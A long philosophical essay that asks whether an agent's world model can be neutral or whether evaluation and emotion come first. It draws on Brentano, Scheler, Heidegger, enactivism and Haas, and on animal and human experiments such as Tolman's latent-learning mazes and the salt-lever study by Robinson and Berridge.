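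According to Majeed, encapsulation saves time in a few emergencies, such as meeting a snake on a path, and perhaps a little mental effort. Its main use is to stop the agent's beliefs from overriding an emotion. He imagines a woman walking through a dark alley who believes in appreciating beauty wherever she can. Her fear keeps her attention on an unfamiliar noise, although her beliefs would direct it to the reflection of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. The same mechanism explains why someone can keep fearing a neighbour's dog that they judge to be harmless.

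This makes it harder to say whether evaluation comes first. A fear that ignores what the agent knows could operate before the agent had much of a world model, but it would be crude. Karen Jones has objected that fixed responses of this kind, which evolved in our ancestors' environment, are a poor guide to modern problems. Majeed answers in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?* that emotions can be both quick and smart, because mechanisms that keep some features of encapsulated systems can still be open to learning. But the smarter an emotion becomes in this way, the more it depends on what the agent has already learned about its surroundings.

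### Fast selection and good selection

According to Silenzi, an agent that solves the frame problem must find what is relevant promptly, and what it finds must be adequate to the task. She concludes that emotions meet the first requirement, because they reduce the information the agent has to process, but she finds no guarantee that they discard only what is irrelevant. The philosopher Dohrn asks why emotions should do better than chance. If they only settle what reason leaves open, a coin toss would do that too. Peter Goldie adds that emotions may systematically mislead us.

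A guarantee is a stronger requirement than Dennett's, which is only that an agent's expectations be "reliable but not foolproof". He points out that intelligent people often overlook large flaws in their plans. Seager tells of a worker who was flushing out a petrol tanker and lit a cigarette lighter to check the water level inside. If emotions explain how people usually find what is relevant, the explanation should also allow for failures like this one.

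Majeed answers the comparison with chance by arguing that biological and cultural evolution favour emotional tendencies that on the whole lead to reasonable success, whereas nothing has shaped a coin toss in this way. This is a good reason to expect emotions to select what is relevant better than chance in circumstances like those that shaped them. But it does not make emotion special among automatic filters, because trial and error can also tune a habit or a learned association.

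### Using a world model and forming one

If these objections fail, and only something evaluative can select what an agent considers, the conclusion would be about how agents deliberate. Milona, in *What "Values" Are Emotions About?*, states de Sousa's idea as the claim that emotions control what strikes us as salient when we deliberate. In Dennett's example, R1D1 has every probability right before its difficulties begin, but it lacks a way to find the one it needs. The household robot could be in the same position after a month of self-supervised learning. Its training signal and categories could be neutral, and it would still need a goal, or something like an emotion, to use what it had learned.

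Majeed cites several philosophers and scientists who believe that emotions also affect what an agent notices. If they are right, the argument extends a little further, because an agent that attends to threats collects more data about threats, and its data are then no longer neutral.

Christopher Hookway gives emotion a role in learning. An emerald is "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue. According to Silenzi, Hookway's explanation is that the prediction of green feels right to us in a way we can't fully justify. If he is correct, feeling helps to determine what people learn from their evidence. But a neural network may also favour green over grue because of how engineers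 built it, without having any feelings about emeralds.

Seager makes the boldest claim, that all perception is emotional perception. He suspects that animals first perceived the properties that mattered to them, and later came to perceive more neutral properties, as guides to these. If so, animals' categories have depended on their values from the beginning. Both this conjecture about evolution and Haas's more general case that valuation does the selecting would need support from outside the frame problem, because that problem arises for an agent that already represents more than it has time to consider, however it came to do so.

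## The argument that evaluation comes before all other cognition

Philosophers debated whether evaluation precedes representation long before anyone stated the frame problem. They asked about single encounters, such as meeting a frightening dog in the street. Either the person is first aware of the dog and then fears it, or they grasp that something is threatening before they grasp what it is.

### Brentano and Husserl: feeling needs an object

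Franz Brentano held that awareness of the object comes first. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he divided mental phenomena into presentations, judgements and emotions. To have a presentation is to have something in mind, as when someone sees, remembers or imagines a dog. According to Drummond, Brentano's class of emotions covers every way in which things attract or repel us, including wishes, decisions and intentions to act.

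Brentano starts by observing that emotions are always about something. A person who is afraid fears something, so they must have that thing in mind. But the same person can see a dog and not care about it. Presentations can therefore occur without emotions, but not the reverse. Brentano thought the same of judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* gives the example of someone uncertain about extraterrestrial life, who must have the idea of such life before they can accept or reject its existence.

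Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it), adapted this argument. He used the term "objectifying acts" for experiences that present an object, such as perceptions, imaginings and judgements. According to Staiti's *Presentations and evaluations* (2023), Husserl held in the *Logical Investigations* that only these acts can relate to an object independently. Joy at a friend's arrival, for example, gets its object from the perception or belief that the friend has arrived. In a later passage that Drummond quotes, Husserl wrote more cautiously that emotional acts "seem according to their essence to be founded acts". Staiti describes the thesis as highly controversial among Husserl scholars and beyond.

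According to Delamare, in *Husserl's Idealism at Work*, Husserl believed that only feelings give us access to values, so a person without feelings could see a landscape but not its beauty.

The argument is a good one for emotions that have an object. It establishes that fear of a dog depends on some representation of the dog, but not that the person acquired this representation without evaluating anything. They may have learned to tell dogs from other animals by being bitten. The representation could also be evaluative already. Mueller (2021) discusses the view that people first become aware of a thing's value and then respond to that value with an emotion. Someone could accept this view and everything Brentano says about objects, and still deny that the categories of a world model are neutral.

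### Scheler: value as the first messenger

Max Scheler argued in *Formalism in Ethics* (1913–16) that people grasp an object's value before its other features, and he called value the "first messenger" of the object's nature. In a later essay he wrote that a child knows sugar is pleasant before knowing it is sweet, and knows medicine is unpleasant before knowing it is bitter. Adults similarly find a person likeable or a room welcoming without being able to say which features make them so. Scheler argued that if the value can be clear while the features are still vague, people can't be working out the value from the features.

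The Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri objected that this left values with nothing to support them. For example, sugar is pleasant because of its properties. But Fernández Beites (2021), in *On the priority of value in its donation mode*, points out that Scheler explicitly accepted this dependence in two later texts. Scheler borrowed Aristotle's distinction between what is first in itself, here the sugar's properties, and what is first for us, here its pleasantness.

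Fernández Beites thinks this answer needs a further step. If people experience a value as belonging to a thing, they must also be aware of some of the thing's properties. She suggests they are aware of these properties without focusing on them, and compares consciousness to the beam of a torch, bright in the middle and dim at the edges. Someone absorbed in a book doesn't notice the hum of the fridge, but when it stops they realise they had been hearing it. In the same way, the beauty of a painting draws a gallery visitor while its colours are at the edge of the beam. The visitor's interest then spreads from the beauty to the colours. Scheler adds that the order he describes need not be one of time, so a thing's value and its properties can appear at once.

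On this reading Scheler and Husserl largely agree. The visitor needs some awareness of the painting to find it beautiful, and its beauty determines what the visitor looks at next. Citing St Augustine, Scheler makes a similar claim that nobody can love something entirely unknown, but that someone who loves a thing they know a little about will come to know it better. This is a plausible account of how values affect what a learner observes, so it counts against the neutrality of the learner's data, but it gives no reason to think that the visitor's first, dim awareness of the colours depended on values.

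In the sugar example, a child who accepts sugar and spits out medicine can already tell them apart, perhaps by taste alone. Scheler's defender could reply that the child tells them apart only by liking one and disliking the other. The example doesn't settle which description is right. That depends on whether the child could still distinguish the two tastes if both were equally pleasant.

### Heidegger: mood lets things matter

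Brentano's argument is weaker for moods such as gloom, which are often not about anything in particular. Martin Heidegger gave moods a basic role in *Being and Time* (1927). He argued that people start out already engaged in activities in which things matter, rather than as observers who collect facts and then attach importance to them. A carpenter treats a hammer as something for driving nails, and usually thinks of it as an object with a certain weight only when something goes wrong.

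Heidegger argued that people can encounter things as threatening, useful or dull only because they are already in a mood, so a mood can't be a reaction to facts they have collected beforehand. A dog can threaten only someone who can be harmed and to whom harm matters. An observer who merely looked at the dog, however closely, would find teeth and muscles but no threat. Heidegger thought that even scientific observation has a mood, a calm in which the observer can let things be and look at them.

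Heidegger is right that a threat is always a threat to someone. But the household robot could learn from watching Anna that dogs sometimes bite, that she crosses the road to avoid them, and that she crosses sooner when they growl. It could predict all this without being at risk itself. Heidegger might answer that the robot would have predictions but no world, because nothing would have any significance for it. This may be true, but "world" has a different meaning in "world model". To show that a world model can't be neutral, his defenders would have to argue that the robot's predictions would also fail.

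### Cognitive bases and affective framing

*In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, by the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, defends a modern version of Brentano's position. They argue that every emotion has a "cognitive base", another mental state from which it gets its content. To be afraid of a dog, a person has to see it, hear it or have beliefs about it.

They reach this view by comparing emotions with perception. Seeing the redness of a tomato requires light, a clear view and a nearby tomato, but no earlier access to its redness. Emotions don't have these limits, because people can regret the lack of justice in their country or hope that Darwinism is true. They suggest the best explanation is that emotions can take their content from any other mental state, including memories and suppositions.

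Deonna and Teroni then locate the evaluation in the attitude instead of the content. When a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they take different attitudes towards the same content. These attitudes are felt readiness to act. An angry person feels their body ready to retaliate, and a frightened person feels theirs ready to neutralise something. The cognitive base therefore doesn't need to represent danger or offence, and could come from a neutral world model.

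On this view, emotion still depends partly on what a person cares about. In *From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements*, Deonna and Teroni write that emotions have motivational bases as well as cognitive ones. They also admit that motivation affects attention, but they claim that perception itself, as distinct from attention and from the judgements people make about what they see, is relatively insensitive to motivation.

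Michelle Maiese treats cognition and feeling as parts of one process, and rejects the division into a cognitive base and an emotional response. She uses the term "affective framing" for the way people appraise their surroundings through bodily feelings of caring. On her view, when the person in the street sees a dog, their bodily feelings help to determine which features of the situation they take in and what these features mean to them, so the fear isn't added after they perceive the dog.

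Maiese, in *Essentially embodied, emotive, enactive social cognition*, argues that decision-making and moral evaluation depend constitutively on affective framing, meaning that the framing is part of these activities and not just a cause of them. In *Breakdowns in embodied emotive cognition*, she supports her account with cases in which the framing is impaired. For people with diminished emotion, the world has lost much of its felt importance, and their moral evaluation and social cognition suffer.

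Such cases are good evidence that people rely on feeling to make decisions and understand each other, but weaker evidence for the constitutive claim. One thing can depend on another that is not part of it, as a lamp depends on a power station. Maiese's claims are also about activities in which something is at stake for a person, so a defender of neutral models could accept them all and still hold that someone can learn where the doors in a building are without affective framing.

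### Living systems and trained networks

Giovanna Colombetti makes a claim that would cover every kind of cognition. Colombetti (2010), in *Enaction, sense-making and emotion*, builds on the enactive approach, according to which organisms bring forth a world of significance through their own activity instead of representing an independent one. Her argument comes to this:

1. A living system continually regenerates the conditions of its own survival, and so keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.
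2. Some conditions help it to do this and others hinder it, so its surroundings are never neutral for it.
3. To cognise is to make sense of one's surroundings from this point of view.
4. Making sense in this way provides values and motivates action, which is also what emotion does.
5. Therefore "there is no room for emotionless cognition".

Her example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, whose work she draws on, derive the bacterium's values from its self-maintenance. Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that this makes value all-or-nothing, so that sugar is good and its absence is bad. He added adaptivity, an organism's ability to monitor and regulate itself relative to the limits within which it can survive. An adaptive bacterium can treat one concentration as better than another, and so has something like preferences.

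Colombetti uses "emotion" to cover much more than fear or joy, which she doesn't attribute to bacteria. She also uses "cognition" broadly, for any process that produces meaning for a living system. These broad definitions make the conclusion easier to reach, because steps 3 and 4 apply both words to the same process. Metapsychology's review of her later book, *The Feeling Body*, notes that a sceptic could accept that emotion and cognition are both integral to how organisms make sense of things, and still resist her stronger claims about how they are related.

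A trained network differs from a bacterium at step 1. It is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. Engineers can copy it, or switch it off for a year and restart it, and it won't have deteriorated. It does nothing to get electricity or repair the hardware. Accurate prediction doesn't keep it in existence the way sugar keeps a bacterium alive. Engineers may delete a network that predicts badly, but that depends on what they want, and a network with a high loss is no less stable than one with a low loss.

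An enactivist could respond that such a network doesn't cognise at all. This follows from Colombetti's definition, but the network might still have a world model. To show that it doesn't, the enactivist would also have to argue that prediction requires self-maintenance. Networks that learn to predict video seem to be counterexamples.

Another response is to give the network something to maintain. Suppose the household robot monitors its battery and returns to its charger when the charge falls below 20 per cent. This resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity, since a charge of 60 per cent is better for staying in operation than one of 30. Colombetti would probably not count this as a concern, because she holds that values and preferences in living systems require metabolism, and the robot doesn't produce its own parts. But even if the battery does give the robot a concern, engineers could take the robot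 on a fixed tour and train its world model on prediction alone. The model would then have formed without any contribution from that concern.

A similar gap remains for living things. Vogelmann's *Enactive Evaluative Sentimentalism* describes Colombetti's view that an affective being draws value-laden distinctions through its own activity. This is plausible for the bacterium, which may distinguish little beyond what helps and harms it, but less plausible for a person who learns that 17 is prime. The person has to stay alive to learn this, but the distinction between prime and other numbers does not depend on what the person needs to survive. The argument from self-maintenance therefore gives a reason to expect every organism to have values, but does not show that those values determine every distinction the organism draws.

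### Haas on valuation and selection

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with classical computers is that they "don't give a damn". She agrees, but wants a more exact account of caring, and finds it in reinforcement learning. A mind cares in the sense that it assesses how things are going against its goals, which may be as basic as survival or as ordinary as getting coffee. Her account of valuation doesn't rely on life or metabolism, and engineers could build this kind of assessment into an artificial agent.

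Valuation is the attribution of reward and value (expected reward) to whatever a mind encounters. She calls it "subpersonal" because it is a mechanism within the person and not something the person does deliberately.

According to Haas, the function of valuation is to solve the selection problem. A mind constantly has to select how to act, and also what to compute, sense, perceive, attend to and remember. She argues that it selects according to the reward and value it has attributed to the alternatives. It may have made that attribution earlier. For example, a newcomer to London may turn left at a junction because turning left has worked before.

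Her weaker thesis, which she defends, is that minds evaluate things as better or worse in addition to representing how they are. She offers three kinds of evidence:

- The brain's reward system is involved in a very wide range of activities, from eating and drinking to planning and language.
- Her thesis makes some better predictions than its rivals. For example, it predicts that reward will affect which of two images a person sees when each eye receives a different one.
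- Damage to the reward system goes together with failures of selection. People are better at remembering to do something later if they expect a payment for it. Haas infers that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, should be worse at this kind of remembering, and most of the studies she cites find that they are.

This evidence supports a broad role for valuation, but it can't isolate the effect of valuation on memory because Parkinson's disease also impairs planning and other executive functions. Haas compares her thesis to the claim that lots and lots of swans are white. The thesis would be wrong if researchers found a meaningful number of cases in which valuation clearly played no part in selection.

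The weaker thesis leaves considerable room for a neutral world model, because a mind must already have alternatives before it can select between them. Haas writes that when each eye receives a different image, the mind does something like see both and perceive only one. That seeing could be neutral even if reward determines which image is perceived. Valuation also depends on context, so it requires some representation of that context. But if a young animal's valuations determine what it senses and remembers, its model learns from a selected part of its surroundings, and its data are not neutral. Haas adds in a note that evaluation affects even belief-like states, which would extend evaluation's influence beyond the data.

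### The stronger thesis

Haas also considers a stronger thesis, that the mind is fundamentally evaluative. She divides it into a scope commitment and a priority commitment, and accepts neither.

The scope commitment is that valuation guides all selection in the mind. Haas considers it too easily falsified, because a single counterexample would refute it and no amount of evidence could prove it. But being easy to falsify is usually a merit in a scientific hypothesis. She also expects the commitment to be false, which is a better objection. Evolution produced a messy mind, and she thinks some of our capacities are probably by-products that don't rely on valuation in any interesting way.

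The priority commitment is that thinking depends on evaluating. People have the memories and beliefs they have because of what they judge to be better or worse. For example, memory would serve to store what may be useful later, rather than to record events as they happened. This might explain why people remember traumatic events in unusual detail. It isn't clear afterward which details will matter, so the mind keeps them all.

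Haas finds this appealing, but objects that the priority commitment can't be falsified. If she can describe any behaviour as the maximisation of reward, no behaviour will count against it. The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports her. Take any policy π, and define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise:

r(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 if not.

An agent that follows π then receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the most it can get. Suppose the household robot has a fault and turns in circles in the hall. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no other behaviour would earn more. The robot "maximises reward" by turning in circles, but we learn nothing from this description that we didn't know from watching it.

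Her other objection is to unifying theories in general. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed that the mind is ultimately imagination, attention or the minimisation of prediction error. Haas thinks such theories encourage people to redescribe a lot of evidence in a single vocabulary, which loses detail, and sometimes to discount evidence that doesn't fit. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that priority is false, because unifying theories can be correct, as several in physics are.

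The memory example also qualifies the charge of unfalsifiability. If memory stores what may be useful, people should forget useless details sooner than useful ones, and researchers can test that. But a failed prediction would refute only the assumption about which details were useful, because a defender of evaluation's priority could always find some other use for the details people remembered.

### Is reward enough?

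In a related proposal, *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues suggest that maximising reward is enough to produce behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. An animal rewarded for gathering nuts would have to become good at perceiving, remembering and planning, because each helps it get more nuts. Similarly, a reward for food would be enough to make the household robot learn the layout of the house.

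Haas separates three claims in this proposal. The epistemological claim is that reward maximisation lets us understand most features of intelligence, and she thinks this is consistent with the priority commitment. The ontological claim is that intelligent processes are processes of reward maximisation. The causal claim is that pursuing reward makes the other abilities emerge. Neither the ontological nor the causal claim follows from her stronger thesis, which is about the function and scope of one process in the mind.

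The causal claim is easier to test than the priority commitment, because engineers can try to build such agents. Silver and colleagues conjecture that reward will be enough in practice, without handcrafting or pre-training. But they don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning can fail in some artificial environments. An agent that fails after years of training might therefore only have needed more experience.

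Even if reward is enough to produce a world model, it doesn't follow that world models require reward. A robot that could learn the layout of a house by seeking food might also learn it by prediction alone. Defenders of neutrality can therefore accept that reward is sufficient, provided that it isn't necessary. The hypothesis does give them one reason for concern, because a robot that learned everything for the sake of food might treat lit and dark rooms as the same.

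### Making priority testable

The order of events in the brain seems the obvious thing to test. Sepulveda Delgado's *From decisions to aesthetic values in cognitive neuroscience* describes a standard account of decisions in which the agent first represents its situation and possible actions, and only then assigns them values. If researchers found that valuation regularly came first, this account would be wrong. In the 1980s, Robert Zajonc and Richard Lazarus debated a similar question, whether feeling can precede cognition.

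But these processes may have no fixed order. Suri, Gross and McClelland, in *Value-Based Decision Making*, challenge the assumption that perception, valuation and action selection happen one after another. They point to ways these processes influence each other, and propose a model in which they interact throughout. Timing would not settle the question in any case, because evaluation could have the priority Scheler gives it while happening at the same time as other cognition, and a process can come first without being necessary for what follows.

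A better test would remove evaluation and see what the agent could still learn. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as evaluation. *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes* (Redish, Schultheiss and Carter, 2016) reports that different ways of measuring value give incompatible rankings. Suppose a rat works harder for food than for sugar water, but takes the sugar water when it can have either at once. Someone who predicted that the rat would remember where the more valuable item was could claim success whichever location it remembered, unless they had named one measure of value in advance.

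Researchers would also have to remove evaluation before the agent learned. An adult with brain damage that impairs evaluation has already formed a model with its help, so the damage might leave that model intact or only stop the person from using it. No one can raise an animal that has never evaluated anything. The closest researchers can come is to let an animal explore a place where nothing affects its food, comfort or safety, and later test how well it knows the layout. If it knows the layout well, that would count against the claim that animals learn only what bears on such needs, though curiosity might still have led the animal to value exploring.

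With artificial agents, engineers can control reward completely. They could send two identical robots along the same fixed route, train one on prediction alone and the other on prediction and reward, and compare the distinctions their models learn. If the robot without reward consistently failed to learn distinctions that the other learned from the same data, this would be evidence that reward is needed. If it learned them equally well, and could then use them for a goal that engineers gave it later, the priority claim would be false for agents of this kind. A defender might reply that prediction error is itself a form of evaluation, or that the robot without reward never had cognition. Either reply would save the claim only by changing what "evaluation" or "cognition" covers.

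## Experiments on animals and people

Engineers can read the loss that trained a network, but psychologists have to infer what an animal learned from what it does later. Each sense of neutrality needs a different kind of experiment:

| Sense | What experimenters can vary | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training signal | whether anything rewards the learner while it learns | rats in a maze without food; links between neutral cues |
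| Neutral data | how the learner explores, or which sights earn a reward | different ways of exploring a maze; images competing to be seen |
| Neutral categories | where the goal is, while recording how the brain represents places | people in a grid of rooms; mice in virtual corridors |
| Replaceable goals | the learner's needs or aims, after it has learned | rats short of salt; people raising an imaginary piglet |

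### Rats in a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed that learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought this account was too simple, and that a rat learns something more like a map.

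In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik compared three groups of hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped units. Each rat ran the maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that the first group's errors fell steadily, while the second group improved only a little. The third group improved sharply on day 12 and, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, did as well from then on as the rats that had found food every day.

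One meal can't explain this improvement, because the rats fed from the start did much worse after their first meal. The ten days without a food reward must have contributed to it. A Q-learning robot learns nothing without reward, so it would be no better prepared on day 11 than on day 1.

It is less clear what the ten days contributed. Rats that have grown used to a maze may be calmer and so learn faster once there is food, even if they don't yet know the way. Two of the three groups also came from another experiment that Tolman and Honzik published the same year, which weakens the comparison. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claim that these studies prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. He also rejected the claim that Tolman's map is the only possible explanation.

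There are other reasons to doubt the map. In Tolman's later "sunburst" maze, rats that had learned a roundabout route to food found it blocked and could choose among many new paths. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of such experiments and found that they replicate poorly and give little evidence that rats take shortcuts. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article in light of later psychology distorts what he meant. But a rat doesn't need a map with distances and directions to have a world model. If it has learned which turn leads to which junction, it has something like the household robot's transition probabilities, and these would be enough to explain what the rats did on day 12.

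### Hunger, fear and curiosity

A critic of neutrality can object that the unrewarded rats still cared about many things. They were hungry, they may have been afraid, and a new maze probably made them curious. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, attributes the slight improvement of the rats that never found food to the small reward of getting out of the maze.

This is a good objection to citing the experiment as a case of learning without any evaluation. The objection is stronger because the rats left the maze at the same place where the food later appeared. Even a weak wish to leave would have given the late-fed rats a reason to learn the route they needed on day 12. A better experiment would put the food somewhere that had never been an exit.

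The objection shows that the rats had values while they were learning, but not that these values determined what they learned. The rats were hungry, but there was no food in the maze until day 11, and what they had already learned helped them find it as soon as it was there. So their knowledge did not depend on a food reward, though it may have depended on curiosity or a wish to get out.

Experimenters could test the remaining possibility, that values affect learning itself, by carrying hungry and well-fed rats, or bold and timid ones, along the same route and comparing what they learned. If the rats learned different things from the same experience, their values would have affected learning itself. If they learned the same things, the critic would have to say that an animal must care at least a little, but that it doesn't matter what it cares about, which is a much weaker claim than de Sousa's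 or Scheler's.

### Links between neutral cues

Experimenters can come closer to removing reward by teaching an animal a link between two cues that have never mattered to it. In sensory preconditioning, they present one neutral cue, A, followed by another, X. Later they pair X alone with food. If the animal then looks for food when A appears, it must have learned the link between A and X before either cue had anything to do with reward. Wilfred Brogden demonstrated the effect in dogs in 1939, using electric shock instead of food.

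Sharpe, Schoenbaum and colleagues used a more complicated version with rats in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (2017). The rats first learned that A leads to X. Then the experimenters presented A together with a new cue, C, and followed both with X. The rats already expected X because of A, so X didn't surprise them and they learned little about C. But when the experimenters briefly activated the rats' dopamine neurons as X appeared, the rats did learn that C leads to X. After X was later paired with food, these rats looked for food when C appeared. In another experiment, suppressing the same neurons during the transition from one cue to the next kept rats from learning the link between the cues as they normally would.

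These results are hard to reconcile with a simple division between facts and values, because Haas and many others connect dopamine signals with errors in predicted reward. One interpretation is that the brain needs its valuation system even to learn that one neutral cue follows another. The other is that dopamine signals surprise more generally, including surprise at unexpected reward.

The rats responded less to C after the food lost its appeal, which favours the second interpretation. If activating the neurons had simply made C attractive, the rats should have kept responding to it. The drop suggests that they had learned what C leads to. The result doesn't show what dopamine neurons do when nobody is activating them artificially. If they signal surprise, a rat's learning about neutral cues resembles training on a prediction loss, and the training signal is neutral, but it isn't neutral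 if they signal reward even when the cues are neutral.

### How exploring and reward affect what is observed

The evidence on neutral data supports neutrality less. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* discusses an experiment by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. One group received food from its first visit to a maze. Two other groups spent time getting used to confinement but didn't explore the maze. A fourth group explored it for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty spot where food would later be. What the rats did before food was introduced significantly affected how they learned once it was available.

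The experimenters decided how each group of rats would spend this time. But outside the laboratory, an animal's hunger and fear influence where it goes, so they can affect its world model just as the light-seeking and food-seeking robots' goals affected theirs.

Reward can also affect what people see when the input to their eyes stays the same. In *Reinforcement of perceptual inference* (2014), Wilbertz, van Slooten and Sterzer showed one eye a striped pattern and the other eye a pattern with perpendicular stripes. This causes binocular rivalry, in which people see one pattern for a while and then the other. The participants gained money only while they saw one particular pattern. Because participants might misreport what they saw to earn more, the experimenters tracked perception indirectly with a target-detection task.

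The rewarded pattern stayed visible for longer relative to the other one. When the experimenters took money away instead, the punished pattern was visible for relatively less time. This fits Haas's prediction about rivalry, but reward changed only how long each pattern lasted. The participants could already distinguish the two directions of stripes before the experiment, and both patterns kept returning.

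### Do goals change the map?

Testing whether categories depend on goals requires comparing how a learner represents the same surroundings under different goals. Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues did this with people in *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). Participants moved a figure through a grid of four connected rooms to reach two goals in succession. A cue indicated how one goal's location depended on the other's. During the task, a brain scanner recorded activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which is important for decisions.

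In both regions, patterns of activity reflected the arrangement of the rooms, like a map. But the map was compressed, so locations cued as goals had more similar patterns than they otherwise would have. People whose maps were more compressed in this way learned the task better.

The participants still told the four rooms apart, although this result resembles the case of the robot that merges lit and dark rooms because both have food. They could find their way through all four rooms, which they couldn't have done if they had merged two of them. The explanation Muhle-Karbe and colleagues propose also leaves the underlying categories intact. In their computational model, the brain represents a person's present location and destination at the same time. A scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, so two rooms can look alike in the scan if a person in either one is thinking about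 the other.

Recordings from individual neurons can separate these possibilities better. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), by Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo, reports recordings from the hippocampus of mice running through virtual environments with a hidden reward. The experimenters moved the reward from time to time. When they did, some neurons kept firing at the same position relative to the reward, while others kept firing at the same place in the environment.

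The mice therefore had one code organised around reward and another organised around places. This counts against both the view that all of an animal's spatial categories are neutral and the view that they all depend on its goals. We can't tell from this how the place code first developed, because the mice were working for rewards throughout. They might have needed a goal to form that code but not to maintain it.

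### When disgusting salt becomes attractive

Replaceable goals are easier to study, because experimenters can change an animal's needs overnight. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When one lever slid into the cage, with a particular sound, a tube delivered a salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats usually refuse it. Another lever predicted sugar, and a control lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

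After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the salt lever appeared, but no salt followed. From the lever's first appearance, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although salt had always tasted disgusting to them. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the control lever. When their sodium levels recovered, the salt lever became much less attractive, again before they had tasted the solution in their new state.

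The rats can't have been relying on a stored value for the lever, because that value was negative. Robinson and Berridge conclude that they remembered a sensory fact, that this lever means saltiness, and worked out its value afresh from the state of their bodies. They describe the change using an equation from Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In the form that fits this experiment, it comes to:

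attraction of the cue = r + log κ + γ × (value of what comes next)

Here *r* is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) depends on the animal's present state. When the rat is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose *r* is −2, nothing of value comes next, and the sodium shortage raises κ to 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, the cue's attraction goes from −2 to −2 + 3 = 1.

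The equation works only if κ increases specifically for salt, because a general increase would also have made the other two levers more attractive. The rat therefore has to remember which lever predicts salt even after the value of salt has completely reversed. This is good evidence for replaceable goals. Zhang and colleagues mention similar results from earlier studies, in which rats short of sodium drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once contained salt, even though they had never tasted salt while short of it.

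The experiment did not test a neutral training signal, because every training trial with the salt lever ended in disgust, which may be why the rats learned about it so quickly. The rats also did not acquire an entirely new goal, because rats inherit an appetite for salt that appears when they need it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* uses the term "alliesthesia" for more familiar changes of this kind, such as water becoming more rewarding when we are thirsty. By contrast, an engineer who gives the household robot a reward for laundry is adding something that may have no counterpart in the robot.

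Even this much flexibility has limits in rats. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had to perform an action to obtain salt. In some of these, rats short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it again and found it pleasant. One part of an animal may be unable to use knowledge that another part can apply to a new goal.

### Piglets, pinecones and quick reactions

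People can take on new goals just by being told about them, but their quick, automatic likes and dislikes may not change to match. Many psychologists have thought that these reactions come from a model-free process like Q-learning, and that only deliberate judgements draw on a model of the world. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) tested this view in three preregistered online experiments, reported in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*.

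An earlier study had found that people's automatic reactions to two imaginary social groups didn't change when they learned that the groups now led to different outcomes. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated the study with 751 people and again found no change. But the participants also thought the group that had originally brought gains was morally better, and they still thought so after the outcomes switched. Their automatic preference could therefore have come from a model of what the groups were like.

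To avoid such moral judgements, Melnikoff and Kurdi replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. In a game with 989 participants, pinecones and seeds each powered a machine that dispensed either food or water. Either food or water made a piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. Participants first tried to grow the biggest piglet. After 20 rounds, some learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Others kept the old aim but learned that food and water had swapped effects. Both groups watched ten more examples of food or water changing the piglet's size, without seeing a pinecone or a seed.

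A standard test then measured how quickly people associated pinecones and seeds with good and bad words. The average preference for the item that had originally helped was 0.38 among people for whom nothing had changed, 0.22 among those with a new aim, and 0.21 among those who had learned new facts. In another experiment, 832 people saw a picture of a pinecone or a seed for 75 milliseconds and then judged whether an abstract painting was pleasant. When nothing had changed, the share of "pleasant" answers was 21 percentage points higher after a picture of the originally helpful item than after a picture of the other item. With either kind of change, the difference was only 3 points.

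So a new goal can change people's automatic evaluations through facts they already know. Participants had to remember which item produced food and which produced water, because they never saw this again after their goal changed. This supports the idea that goals can be replaced, though in the first of these two tests more than half of the old preference remained. It also means that a quick evaluation doesn't necessarily come before any knowledge of the world.

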